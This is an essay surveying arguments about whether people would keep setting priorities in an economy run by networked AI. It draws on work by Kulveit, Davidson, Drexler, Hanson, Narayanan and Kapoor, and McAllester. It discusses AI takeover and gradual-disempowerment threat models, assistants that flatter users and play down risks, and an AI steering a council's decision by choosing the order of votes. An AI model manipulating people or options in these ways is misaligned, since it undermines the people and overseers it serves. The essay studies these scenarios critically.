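Employers pay wages because they need workers, and what workers buy with those wages influences what firms produce. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have reasons to educate people, keep them healthy and give them some representation. A government that raised its revenue from automated companies would have less reason to do any of this. If machines also replaced its soldiers and police officers, it would no longer have to worry that people in those jobs might refuse an order.

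Culture has also depended on people. In the past, groups whose beliefs kept their members from working or surviving lost out to other groups. If machines did the work, a group could hold such beliefs and still prosper. The researcher Tom Davidson disagrees with much of the paper but praises this part of it in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025).

Changes in one area could speed up changes in another. A company that profits from automation can lobby for looser rules, and a public that gets most of its news from machines may come to think it should hand them more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to stop the process, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for doing so. They think the loss of human influence could be permanent and could lead to human extinction.

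Politicians could lose control of priorities in this way while still voting on every budget. Davidson quotes a passage in which they rely on AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law is. If a minister chooses among three energy plans after an AI system has left out a fourth, both have made a decision about priorities.

It is uncertain how much being useful protects people. Pensioners do little paid work, yet democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. This suggests that political rights give people some protection even when they do little work. But pensioners live in societies that still need workers and soldiers, so their treatment is weak evidence of how people would fare in a society that needs neither.

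### Owners, laws and honest advisers

Davidson objects that people who lost their wages could still keep their wealth, because they could own capital and have AI systems invest it for them. If the systems earned wages, those wages might fall to the cost of running them, since it would be easy to make more systems, and governments could tax whatever was left. On this account, the income from the machines' work would go to the people who owned the capital. Davidson expects that to concentrate power among a few people, which is bad for most people but leaves some of them in charge.

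Defenders of the gradual account reply that ownership depends on a state that enforces it. A worker who loses all her savings can earn more, but someone who lives entirely on investments can't. They also doubt that formal rights will continue to bring real control. Britain's tax authority, for example, collects money in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how much it collects or where it goes. This example shows that a title can outlast the power behind it, but not that power can slip away unnoticed, because English kings did not lose their power quietly. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II lost his throne in a revolution.

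Another objection is that only a few people would have to agree to slow down. Davidson points out that a handful of countries and companies lead in AI, and dozens of people control them. These countries and companies deal with one another repeatedly, so each has a reason to keep its promises, and governments can regulate companies. In the example above, a law requiring human approval at both firms would keep their shares equal, but it would leave them with a combined $438 million after ten years, instead of $960 million if both let software decide. A firm in a country without the law could overtake them, as in the futures that Critch and Christiano describe, although Critch notes that competition has sometimes raised safety standards. An agreement would also have to divide the gains from cooperating, and there may be no division that everyone accepts as fair.

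Advice might help the leaders to agree. Davidson argues that if developers had learned to make AI systems honest and loyal, leaders would have superintelligent assistants to warn them of impending disaster. One reply is that leaders already choose bad advisers and ignore good ones. Another is that a citizen's cheap assistant would face the far more powerful one that a large company could afford.

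Davidson also tried to make the best case against his own view. He imagined about 20 leading AI companies in several rival blocs. In this scenario, most customers prefer assistants that flatter them and play down the long-term risks. A minority wants the truth, but its members are uneasy about AI and start fewer companies, so their share of the economy shrinks. Davidson found this more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that everyone losing power despite loyal AI was about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by disloyal AI.

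He also questions whether handing over decisions would be a loss, since people are often selfish and incompetent and a loyal system might choose better on their behalf. Someone who cares only about good results could accept that argument, but someone who thinks a community should choose its own priorities would still have lost something, however well the system chose.

Jedlička (2026) makes a different complaint in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that gradual scenarios leave out organised opposition. Jedlička finds that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues includes only feedback that makes matters worse. But people also react to what they expect, as when depositors who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Fear of losing control to AI might therefore set off a political upheaval long before machines were capable of taking control. This criticism applies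 less to Christiano and Critch, who both describe people pushing back, although too late or in too few countries. It also doesn't show that opposition would succeed, since a conflict between the United States and China could lead both to automate faster. Opposition would have a better chance if it came early. A firm that began using investment software last month can return the decision to its committee, but ten years after dissolving the committee, it may no longer employ anyone who understands the business well enough to serve on one.

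## The case that many systems would share the work and none would plan the whole

No one plans a large city's whole food supply. Farmers, hauliers, wholesalers and shopkeepers each handle a part, and they coordinate mostly through orders and prices. Several writers expect a networked intelligence to work in much the same way. Many AI systems and people would invent things and decide how to use them, and together they would achieve more than any one of them could plan or understand. If these writers are right, the takeover argument fails because it assumes that one system could get far ahead of everyone else. Some of them also expect people to keep a say in what the network does, but that claim needs separate support.

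### Coordination without command

Francis Heylighen, a systems theorist in Brussels, has developed the idea of a "global brain" since the 1990s. In *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, he uses the term for the intelligent network that people form with the technologies that connect them. Because people are parts of this brain, it could not push them aside as a separate machine might.

*The Global Brain*, a later abstract by Heylighen, describes how such a network could organise itself. "Challenges", which may be problems, opportunities or questions, pass along links between people and devices. A link becomes stronger whenever someone benefits from a challenge that arrived along it. Suppose a plant pathologist keeps getting useful photographs of diseased cassava from one farmers' forum and very few from another. The pathologist will look at the first forum more often, and software that routes questions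 will learn to send more of them along that link. Eventually most pictures of sick plants reach somebody who can identify the disease, although nobody planned the route. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* compares this to ants reinforcing a trail, and to websites where people freely improve one another's contributions.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, expects command to give way to coordination because of Ashby's law of requisite variety. This principle from cybernetics holds that a controller needs at least as much variety as the thing it controls. The head of a complex organisation can't match the variety of all its departments, so it makes sense to check each department's results and let it choose its methods. A hospital, for example, can tell a cleaning firm which rooms to clean and to what standard, and let the firm choose the machines and products.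 Heylighen expects more contracting out of this kind, and fewer layers of management, as communication gets cheaper.

The cleaning firm makes the design decisions, and the hospital keeps the priority decision. For society as a whole, Heylighen leaves priorities to governments, voters and markets, where demand "decides" which goods get made. But the theory does not specify how much of that demand has to come from people, and the market would respond just as efficiently if software did most of the buying.

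Heylighen rejects the fear that a global brain would be totalitarian. He predicts more freedom and diversity, and expects the global brain to become benevolent in practice. The mechanism he describes only weakly supports the prediction of benevolence, because links grow stronger when they benefit participants, and a person who contributes nothing useful has little influence on them. Heylighen also observes that individuals and whole countries find it ever harder to stay out of the global economy, so people may have little choice about joining the network even if nobody commands it.

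### Inventing as a collection of services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler (2019) applied a similar idea to invention. His model, Comprehensive AI Services, describes a growing collection of AI services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a component, rather than one superintelligent agent. These services include developing new services. AI research could therefore accelerate as separate tools took over more of its tasks, without any system having to rewrite itself. On this model, AI research can produce agents but does not need them to advance.

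Drexler applies the model to medicine. Nate Soares, in a paper on how machines might learn human values, had imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer and starts stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. Drexler replies that cancer research involves very different activities, such as modelling cells, running experiments, managing projects and judging competing proposals, and he finds it hard to imagine developers treating them as one task for one system to learn. Different systems would do these jobs, and people would oversee the investment of resources, experiments on living subjects and the treatment of patients, as law and institutional rules already require in many cases.

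The model is partly a forecast and partly advice. Drexler does not think it rules out dangerous agents, since a society with such services could easily build one. But the agent would arrive in a world that already had comparable abilities, so it would lack the lopsided advantage that Bostrom's "superpowers" depend on.

Drexler also gives a reason why competition need not stop people from setting priorities. Speed matters in what he calls tactical decisions, such as steering a missile or trading shares, and people will hand many of those to machines. Strategic decisions are less urgent, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. This is a good reply to the earlier example of two investing firms, in which the firm whose people approved every round fell behind. That firm's board could instead approve one strategy a year and let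 software complete four rounds within it, and the firm would then grow as fast as its rival.

The board would still depend on whoever drew up the options. Drexler thinks that advisory systems can set out costs, benefits and risks without being built to win acceptance, but he concedes that competition may favour systems with "perversely appealing messages". His prediction about who keeps authority covers only "senior human decision makers", who he expects will see little benefit in giving it up. That may well be true of a president or a chief executive, but it gives everyone else no particular protection. Drexler's more recent essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* describes intelligence as a resource that people can steer through structured workflows, which also leaves open which people would steer it.

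### Why one project might not pull away

Robin Hanson made the economic case for many competing systems in a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements across the economy. No project could produce them all, so each would have to buy, copy or trade for most of what it used, and its rivals could do the same. He thought projects that shared their parts would beat those that built everything themselves. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion could happen inside a single project, and he answered that AI systems might differ so much internally that a part of one would be useless in another.

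Hanson also pointed out that farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, and the places that adopted them early did well, but no single village or factory town ended up owning everything. These are only two cases, and people made both changes at human speed, but they show that a large jump in growth need not have a single winner.

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson describes how a competitive world might work if its workers were "ems", software emulations of particular human brains. Because ems are easy to copy, labour becomes so plentiful that wages fall to roughly the cost of running an em, and the economy doubles every month or so. Most ems are descended from a few hundred highly productive people, and the copies of each person form a clan whose members trust one another. No single em rules this world. Ordinary humans live in retirement on what they had invested beforehand,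 and Hanson thinks they could live well as long as the ems respected their property. Humans would have almost no part in deciding what the ems designed or built.

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, also expect many minds, but they argue from history that each earlier leap in intelligence came from a new form of social organisation rather than better individual brains. They say primate intelligence grew with the size of the group. Language let people build on what others knew without having to rediscover it, and writing, law and bureaucracy later let institutions plan over longer periods than any of their members could. They predict that the next leap will involve billions of people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents, in a society that grows "like a city".

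They find support for this inside AI systems. Two of them worked with other colleagues to study reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem in writing before they answer. The written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B contains what they call a "society of thought", an internal conversation with questions and corrections from different points of view. When the researchers strengthened this conversation, they found that it accounted for the models' advantage on hard problems. It developed even though training rewarded the models only for correct answers.

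This is evidence that argument improves reasoning, even within one system. It is weak evidence about how many parties would hold power, because all the voices run on the same model and produce one answer. If one system held all the power, arguing with itself would improve its decisions without making it share that power.

### An auction for laboratory time

If no system planned the whole, the systems would need another way to divide scarce resources. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, suggest markets in which AI agents bid for computing power, data and specialised tools on behalf of their users. In science, an agent might pay for access to another organisation's instruments. They compare this with how funders choose among research proposals today, though the agents could trade much faster and in much smaller amounts.

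To make such a market fair, they borrow an idea from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent starts with the same amount of a special currency. The auction's result should pass Dworkin's "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another user's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

Take a laboratory that offers 15 hours on a microscope and 15 hours on a robotic workbench. Three teams want the time, and each team's agent has 100 credits. The malaria team finds a microscope hour four times as useful as a bench hour. The battery team finds a bench hour three times as useful as a microscope hour, and the soil team finds them equally useful. If both instruments start at 8 credits an hour, the teams can afford 37.5 hours between them, but only 30 are for sale, so the prices rise. At 10 credits an hour, everything sells:

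| Team | Usefulness of one hour (microscope, bench) | Hours bought | Usefulness of purchase | Usefulness of an equal split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 4, 1 | 10 microscope | 40 | 25 |
| Soil | 1, 1 | 5 of each | 10 | 10 |
| Battery | 1, 3 | 10 bench | 30 | 20 |

Two teams do better than if the laboratory had given every team 5 hours on each instrument, and the third does no worse. No team would swap with another, so the result passes the envy test. Nobody had to compare malaria with batteries or know what all three teams were trying to do.

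The result depends on how many credits each team starts with, though. Suppose the battery team has a rich sponsor and starts with 400. The price of microscope time now settles at about 13.3 credits an hour and bench time at about 26.7. The battery team buys all 15 bench hours, and the other two teams get 7.5 microscope hours each. The soil team would prefer the battery team's hours to its own, so the envy test fails. The effect may also last beyond the week, because a laboratory that sees bench time selling for twice the price of microscope time has a good reason to buy another bench.

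Whoever hands out the credits has therefore decided much of what gets priority before the bidding starts. Tomašev and colleagues recognise this when they discuss "mission economies", in which a market directs agents towards a public goal such as slowing climate change. They assume people have first agreed on the mission through a democratic process.

They also list problems that equal credits would not solve. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly, and in early studies people with better AI negotiators got better deals. People who have no agent, or don't want one, would go unrepresented. Oversight would also be difficult, since agents could make thousands of decisions in an instant. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices that many researchers attribute to automated trading, as a warning.

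### Copies that coordinate from the centre

Human organisations delegate partly because people communicate slowly. A chief executive who spent five minutes with each of 10,000 employees would need nearly 21 working weeks, and would have forgotten most of the conversations by the end. Managers therefore summarise for other managers, and information is lost at every level. Ten thousand copies of an AI executive could hold all the conversations in five minutes and then pool what they had heard.

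*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that shares three authors with *Virtual Agent Economies*, requires a superintelligence to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working for ten years on a single problem. It suggests that an economy of many agents coordinating through prices and auctions could reach that level. But it also points out that AI agents could be copies of one model with the same goals, and that these copies could exchange information quickly enough for a central planner to direct a very large group.

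This weakens two of Heylighen's reasons for expecting command to fade. Ashby's law counts against a small head office, but a centre made of thousands of copies might have enough variety to keep up with what it controls. Heylighen also relies on the theory that organisations exist because finding suppliers, comparing them and agreeing on contracts takes effort. If that effort falls, an organisation can buy in more of what it needs. But fast communication also makes a large organisation easier to run, so organisations could shrink or grow, depending on whether the effort of contracting or of managing drops more.

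Central coordination also has limits. Human groups benefit from members who know different things. Genewein and colleagues call it an open question how far copies of one model, perhaps with different instructions, could benefit in the same way. Copies may all make the same mistake. Friedrich Hayek argued that much economic knowledge is scattered among individuals and hard to collect. Tomašev and colleagues cite a traffic-control study in which a planner that directed most of the vehicles could not both give every driver a reason to cooperate and withstand competitors. Competition produced the best overall result. The study covers one narrow problem, but it shows that better communication does not always favour central control.

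Genewein and colleagues expect different forms of organisation to suit different situations, and a mixture seems more likely than either extreme. The world might contain several huge collectives, each centrally planned and trading with the others. No single system would then plan the whole, but a few would plan most of it.

Copies also create a problem for the safeguards that Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas propose. They write that "power must check power" and want AI systems with different values to audit one another. For instance, a labour department's system might check a company's hiring software for discrimination, and a court's system might review the software that a government department uses to assess risk. If both systems in an audit run on the same underlying model, they may share the flaw that the audit is supposed to find.

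### Whether people keep a say

Evans and colleagues claim both that no single system would plan the whole and that people would keep a say, writing that "humans remain in the loop" of the institutions they imagine. These claims are separate, because many systems could share the decisions without the outcome depending on what people want. Evans and colleagues also argue that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are defined roles, whoever fills them. If so, it could work just as well with a machine as judge, and nothing in the arrangement would keep a person in the job. Their example of a Sumerian scribe has a similar difficulty. The scribe kept the grain accounts without understanding what they did for the economy, so he was part of an intelligent system but had very little influence on it.

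The laboratory auction can show how one of the two claims can be true while the other is false. In its first version, the three human teams hold all the credits, so they could change how all 30 hours are used by changing what they want to study. Some AI agents then join the auction. They trade on their own account, save what they earn and arrive with 2,700 credits between them. If they want the two instruments equally, the price rises to 100 credits an hour, and each human team can afford one hour. No agent has planned anything or broken a rule, and every team still has its 100 credits, but people now decide how only 3 of the 30 hours are used.

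It is also possible for people to have a say when one system does all the planning, so all four combinations can occur:

| | People's wishes change the outcome | People's wishes hardly matter |
|---|---|---|
| **One system plans the whole** | An obedient superintelligence carries out a parliament's decisions | A singleton pursues goals of its own |
| **No system plans the whole** | Agents bid with credits that belong to people | Ems run the economy while humans live in retirement |

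Critch's production web also belongs in the bottom right-hand corner, since its firms compete with one another and nobody directs them.

Having many systems may still make it easier for people to keep some influence. They could compare the advice of rival systems, switch systems, or ask one to expose the faults of another, and a single failure would be less likely to remove everyone's influence at once. But competition would not remove the problem that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because rival systems have little reason to serve people whose money and work none of them needs.

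## The case that people would keep setting the goals

On the fourth view, a networked intelligence could do nearly all the designing while people kept choosing what it worked on. Voters, owners and customers would decide what they wanted, and machines would find the best way to supply it. A single obedient planner could serve those goals, so this view doesn't require many competing systems.

### Why skill does not settle goals

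In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the Scottish philosopher David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how the second could follow from the first. On the usual reading, his point is that facts alone cannot prove that anyone ought to do anything, because such a proof also needs a premise about what matters.

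In the city with the old water mains, suppose the network predicts that delaying the water work for a year would make 200 people ill, and that delaying the housing would leave 50 families in temporary rooms for another winter. Even if both forecasts are perfect, water should come first only if a family's winter matters less than four illnesses. More research on pipes or germs would not settle that comparison. The network could ask the residents or predict their answers, but the city would still need to accept that residents' views should decide, and to choose how to combine them when they differ.

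Bostrom makes a similar point about minds. His orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" here to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, which is narrower than his 1998 definition. The best-known illustration is his "paperclip maximiser", retold in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026). This AI's only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, so it turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips, and better engineering would only help it do this faster.

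Some philosophers think that moral truths exist and that any fully rational mind would discover and act on them. Bostrom answers that a system could be extremely good at planning without being fully rational in this sense. But if a superintelligence did find such truths, it might judge priorities better than any parliament, and people would have a reason to let it set them.

The orthogonality thesis only partly supports the fourth view. If skill doesn't determine goals, the goals could come from people, but they could also come from an accident of training, which is why Bostrom uses the same thesis to argue that superintelligence is dangerous. The thesis implies that brilliant designers could serve human priorities, but whether they would depends partly on who has authority over them.

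### Owners, regulators and courts

Owning something often gives people the right to make decisions about it. A factory's owner may close it without knowing how its machines work. The law generally treats AI systems as tools or products, so the people and organisations that own or use them have the right to decide what the systems are for.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, which they define as the ability to change its surroundings. Many AI safety researchers assume that very capable systems will become powerful, and try to give them good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop capable systems from gaining that power. An organisation can audit a system before using it, monitor it afterwards, give it access only to what its task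 requires, and make its actions reversible. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of supervising machines and specifying what they should do.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that firms will mostly keep AI under human control out of self-interest, because poorly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes. Where firms can push the cost of an accident onto others, regulation and liability can make them pay. In self-driving cars, for example, Cruise took more risks than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. The paper acknowledges that neither markets nor regulators did enough about social media, because it is hard to prove that a particular feed harmed anyone. Research priorities may be more like social media than like cars, since a patient can hardly sue over a drug that nobody chose to develop.

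A larger difficulty is that Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect AI to become much more capable than people who use AI themselves. They predict, for instance, that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting political events. They say control is much easier if AI stays within that limit, so a networked intelligence that far exceeded every human institution would weaken their case.

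Part of the argument could still hold for a vastly superior intelligence. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many limits on a system's power lie outside it, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design. For example, a planning program does not gain a licence to build reactors by getting better at planning. They also say they do not know what would come after the world they describe. In their 2026 essay for the Knight Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they prefer ordinary lawmaking to emergency restrictions but concede that the US government is not very good at ordinary lawmaking.

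### Steering an automated economy by buying things

In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026), the computer scientist David McAllester imagines an economy in which machines do all the work, including management. He argues that this economy should provide what people want, as shown by what they buy, with each purchase serving as a kind of vote on what to produce.

His model comes from Leonid Kantorovich, a Soviet economist who worked out a mathematical method of planning production in 1939 and later won a Nobel Prize for it. There is a list of goods and a list of processes that turn some goods into others. In slightly simplified notation, the amount of good i left over for consumers is

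x(i) = E(i) + the sum over all processes k of z(k) × [Out(k,i) − In(k,i)].

Here E(i) is the natural supply of the good, z(k) is the rate at which process k runs, and Out and In are the amounts of the good that the process makes and uses when it runs at a rate of one. No x(i) can be negative, because a plan cannot use more of a good than there is. The planner tries to maximise the total value of what consumers receive, using the prices at which they would buy exactly what is on offer.

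Some goods, like an engine that goes straight into a car, never reach consumers and so have no market price. Kantorovich's theorem shows that a plan is optimal if and only if these goods can be given "shadow prices" at which every process in use breaks even and no idle process would make a profit.

Suppose a solar farm supplies 120 units of electricity a day, and nothing else is scarce. A blanket takes 1 unit to make and a lamp takes 3. Twelve people each spend $100 a day, six of them only on blankets and six only on lamps, so each product brings in $600 a day.

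The planner begins by making 90 blankets and 10 lamps. Blankets sell for $6.67 and lamps for $60. A unit of electricity therefore earns $6.67 in a blanket but $20 in a lamp, and no single price for electricity lets both processes break even. If the planner makes three fewer blankets, consumers lose goods worth $20 and gain a lamp worth $60. The planner should keep shifting electricity to lamps until a unit earns the same in both uses.

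| | Blankets | Lamps | Price of a blanket | Price of a lamp | Earned by a unit of electricity (blankets, lamps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First plan | 90 | 10 | $6.67 | $60 | $6.67, $20 |
| Break-even plan | 60 | 20 | $10 | $30 | $10, $10 |
| Three people switch from blankets to lamps | 30 | 30 | $10 | $30 | $10, $10 |
| Original buyers, but a new lamp needs only 2 units | 60 | 30 | $10 | $20 | $10, $10 |

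In the third row, people have changed their priorities and production has changed to match. In the fourth, a machine has invented a better lamp that, at the old prices, would cost $20 to make and sell for $30, so the old plan fails the test and the planner adopts the new design. The machine made the design decision, but the buyers still determined how much electricity went to each product.

A central computer could find these plans by calculation, or separate firms could find them by seeking profits. McAllester considers the two essentially equivalent, so purchases could in principle steer either a single planner or many competing systems.

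The test checks only small changes to a plan, so it could miss a much better plan that is very different. McAllester also leaves open whether an automated search for improvements would keep matching what people buy as the economy evolved. Purchases also give little information about some of the most important priorities. Nobody can buy a vaccine that does not exist yet, and few people would pay for their own share of a new water main. Voters or owners would have to set those priorities in some other way.

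### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a political case for the fourth view. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) quotes him as saying that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and that elected governments must shape AI's future. He proposed four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and the public should have reason to trust that AI is a force for good.

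None of this binds anyone yet. Burnham hopes that the G20 group of large economies will agree to a "Manchester Compact" while Britain chairs it in 2027. Before that, Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, will publish standards "for discussion". He asked AI companies to be transparent but did not announce a law requiring it. He promised to pass a cyber security bill that would cover data centres and essential services such as water, and would require serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. Its rules concern the safety of computer systems and would not reserve any decision for people.

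The G20 has no court, so a compact would bind companies only where governments wrote it into law. The United States may not do so, since President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain itself showed little urgency about legislating before Burnham took office in July. In a House of Lords debate in January, which Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces, a peer asked for a timetable for laws on superintelligence, and the minister replied by describing the work of existing regulators.

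Even if every country adopted the guardrails, this kind of control might be only a veto. A health minister who can switch off a research network can stop a malaria programme it proposes, but cannot use that power to create a tuberculosis programme that nobody has thought of.

### When the means change the ends

Hume's gap concerns what facts can prove, so it doesn't prevent a new technology from changing what people want. The political theorist Langdon Winner called this "reverse adaptation", which he defined in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) as "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means".

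Winner's argument begins with the size of modern technical systems. A large electricity company depends on fuel suppliers, customers and laws, any of which could disrupt its work, so its managers plan ahead and try to control them. Goals set by outsiders can also disrupt the plan, which gives the managers a reason to influence those goals too. They may do this by controlling markets, lobbying regulators, advertising, finding a new mission when the old one is complete, or announcing a crisis that only expansion can solve.

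Winner gives many examples. After the moon landings, NASA proposed a space shuttle and other projects, and the underlying argument was always that the organisation should be kept together. Power companies spent millions advertising electrical appliances while warning of an energy crisis. They also held much of the information about the shortage, so outsiders could not easily ask about other solutions. An official of the College Board, which runs American university entrance exams, warned that schoolteachers would stop requiring writing if the board's multiple-choice tests did not measure it.

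A networked intelligence could make this much worse. If it can design a drug in a week but makes little progress on loneliness, a health ministry may gradually come to see its job as producing drugs, even though nobody has taken the decision away from it.

Winner writes that people still want things and make decisions at every stage, and that reverse adaptation is neither universal nor always wrong. He suggests finding out how much of the US federal budget follows this pattern but does not attempt it, so his examples show that it happens, but not how often. The American supersonic airliner, which he lists among the projects that needed a purpose, also counts partly against him because Congress stopped funding it in 1971.

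Defenders of the fourth view can also reply that new means often improve people's goals. Someone who learns to read may start wanting books, and would be unlikely to want to go back. Winner himself accepts that needs have always depended on what was available. A ministry could partly protect itself by writing down its goals before asking the network what is feasible, and by publicly explaining any later change. This would help more against gradual drift than against a very persuasive system. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will greatly outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. But reverse adaptation does not require that, because it can change what people believe their interests are.

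### Who draws up the options

AI already helps write the texts that politicians decide on. The New Statesman (2026) reported that text from a language model had appeared in an act of Parliament, and that officials were also using AI to summarise ministers' briefings. It added that American and Chinese companies had built the underlying models, so Britain did not control them.

Whoever prepares a decision can greatly influence it, even if every option is considered and everyone votes freely. For example, a council with three groups of equal size might have to choose one project. The first group ranks water first, then housing, then buses. The second ranks housing first, then buses, then water, and the third ranks buses first, then water, then housing. If the council votes on two projects at a time, water beats housing, housing beats buses, and buses beat water, each by two groups to one.

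If most voters prefer housing to buses, water to housing, and buses to water, a network that chooses the order of paired votes can make any of the three win. For water to win, it puts housing against buses first, and then the winner, housing, against water. For buses to win, it starts with water against housing. It can do this without casting a vote or lying to voters.

Such cycles do not always occur. A project that would beat each of the others one-on-one wins in any voting order, provided that it is on the list. The council could also choose the voting order at random, let any member add an option, or ask a rival system for a second list, although a second list helps less if both systems run on the same model. Human officials have long drafted options for ministers, who sometimes reject them all.

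### Votes that cost money

McAllester accepts that rich people have more influence than poor people when purchases determine what gets made. He sets the problem aside in his model, but suggests that prices would reflect human values better if everyone had the same basic income.

In the blanket and lamp example, both processes break even, so all $1,200 that people spend pays for electricity and goes to whoever owns the solar farm. If the twelve people own it equally, each receives $100 to spend the next day. Now suppose one of the lamp buyers acquires a larger share and receives $650, while the others get $50 each. Spending on blankets falls to $300 and spending on lamps rises to $900. The planner makes 30 blankets and 30 lamps, as it did when three people changed their minds. The plan still passes Kantorovich's test, even though nobody has changed their mind this time and the six people who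 want blankets get half as many.

O'Neill and colleagues make this objection to markets in general. They add that advertising shapes what people want, and that people do not always want what is good for them in the long run. An advertisement that turned three blanket buyers into lamp buyers would also result in 30 of each.

The standard reply is to redistribute money first and then let people buy what they like. This draws on the second theorem of welfare economics, which says that, under certain conditions, markets can reach any efficient outcome if a government first redistributes what people own. An outcome is efficient if nobody could be better off without making someone else worse off. Perrier (2026) argues in *Post-AGI Economies* that advanced AI could break the theorem's conditions. A system might manipulate people's preferences, which economists use to judge whether an outcome is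 good. Institutions might be unable to check what a more capable system had done. And there may be some rights, such as a person's right to make certain choices, whose loss no payment could make up for.

Redistribution also needs a government that is able and willing to carry it out, and on the gradual account, a government that no longer needed workers would have less reason to do so. O'Neill and colleagues support measures such as basic income and wealth taxes but think sharing out income is not enough while a few people hold most of the wealth. They suggest that advanced AI might one day help societies allocate resources by need. Machines would produce a range of policy options, and the public would debate and vote on them. Poorer people would then have an equal vote but would depend even more on whoever drew up the options.

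### Approving what nobody can check

A committee that cannot judge a proposal adds very little by approving it. Suppose a network sends the committee 100 designs, 5 of them dangerous, and the committee cannot tell which. If it rejects 10 at random, it will on average block 0.5 dangerous designs and 9.5 good ones. Its members will soon learn that rejecting designs does more harm than good and start approving everything.

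Narayanan and Kapoor agree that requiring a person to approve every decision usually fails, because the person starts approving things without really checking them or a less careful competitor wins. Narayanan and Kapoor would have people step in only when monitoring finds a problem. If a monitor flagged four of the five dangerous designs and a tenth of the good ones, the committee would examine about 14 designs instead of 100. It could send those to specialists or test them on a small scale. This works best when mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them, as they can by replacing a bad pump. It works less well for something like a gene that spreads through wild mosquitoes, which may be impossible to recall.

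Another reply is that people can judge priorities without understanding designs, as patients do when they decide whether to have an operation. A parliament could choose between a malaria vaccine and a new power grid without following the biology or the engineering. This works only if the forecasts of what each project would achieve are honest and roughly right, and someone can check them. Checking them may be very difficult if they come from the most capable system in the world. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) quotes a letter in which the AI Security Institute told Burnham that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

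## Whether one system could know enough to allocate resources

To direct the world's resources well, a single system would have to know what all the land, labour, machines and materials could do, and how much people wanted the results. The takeover argument depends on a superintelligence being able to learn enough of this. Heylighen and others who expect many systems to share the work doubt that any central system could. Economists have argued about this question since 1920 in the socialist calculation debate. They were thinking of governments that owned every factory, but most of their arguments apply to any central planner, including a machine.

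### From Mises to Hayek

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises started the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He pointed out that a state that owns all the mines, factories and railways never buys or sells them, so they have no prices. People could still swap their rations, perhaps five cigarettes for a cigar, which would give consumer goods a price. But a state considering a new railway would have to weigh cheaper transport against the iron, coal, machines and labour needed to build it. Without prices, Mises argued, the state has no common unit for comparing the savings with the costs, so it can only guess.

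Mises thought a state could decide without calculation that it would rather have 1,000 hectolitres of wine than 500 of oil. The harder part was making the wine without wasting things that would be more useful elsewhere. A city choosing between copper and plastic water pipes has the same problem. Copper may make the better pipe, but if power stations urgently need copper, the city should use plastic. The best design therefore depends on shortages elsewhere in the economy. A network that knew everything about engineering would still need prices, or something that did the same job, to make good design decisions.

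The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in 1936 and 1937 with a scheme he called market socialism. According to Econlib's *Oskar Ryszard Lange*, the government would own the major industries and a central planning board would set prices. The board would not need to know the right prices in advance. In a passage reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, Lange has the board start with random prices and let managers and consumers respond to them. It would then raise the price of anything that ran short and lower the price of anything that piled up, much as a market does. Abba Lerner defended a similar scheme.

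Friedrich Hayek, who had also taken part in the 1930s debate, thought such schemes assumed away the real difficulty. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) argued that no single mind ever has the facts a planner would have to start from. He granted that a well-chosen group of experts might have the best scientific knowledge, but much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a foreman knows that a machine is standing idle. This knowledge can't reach a planner as statistics, because statistics lump together things that differ in place and quality. It also goes out of date quickly, and Hayek thought economic problems arise only because things change.

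Hayek therefore wanted to leave decisions to the "man on the spot", who could learn from prices the little he needed to know about everyone else. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises and users economise on it, without having to know whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for tin.

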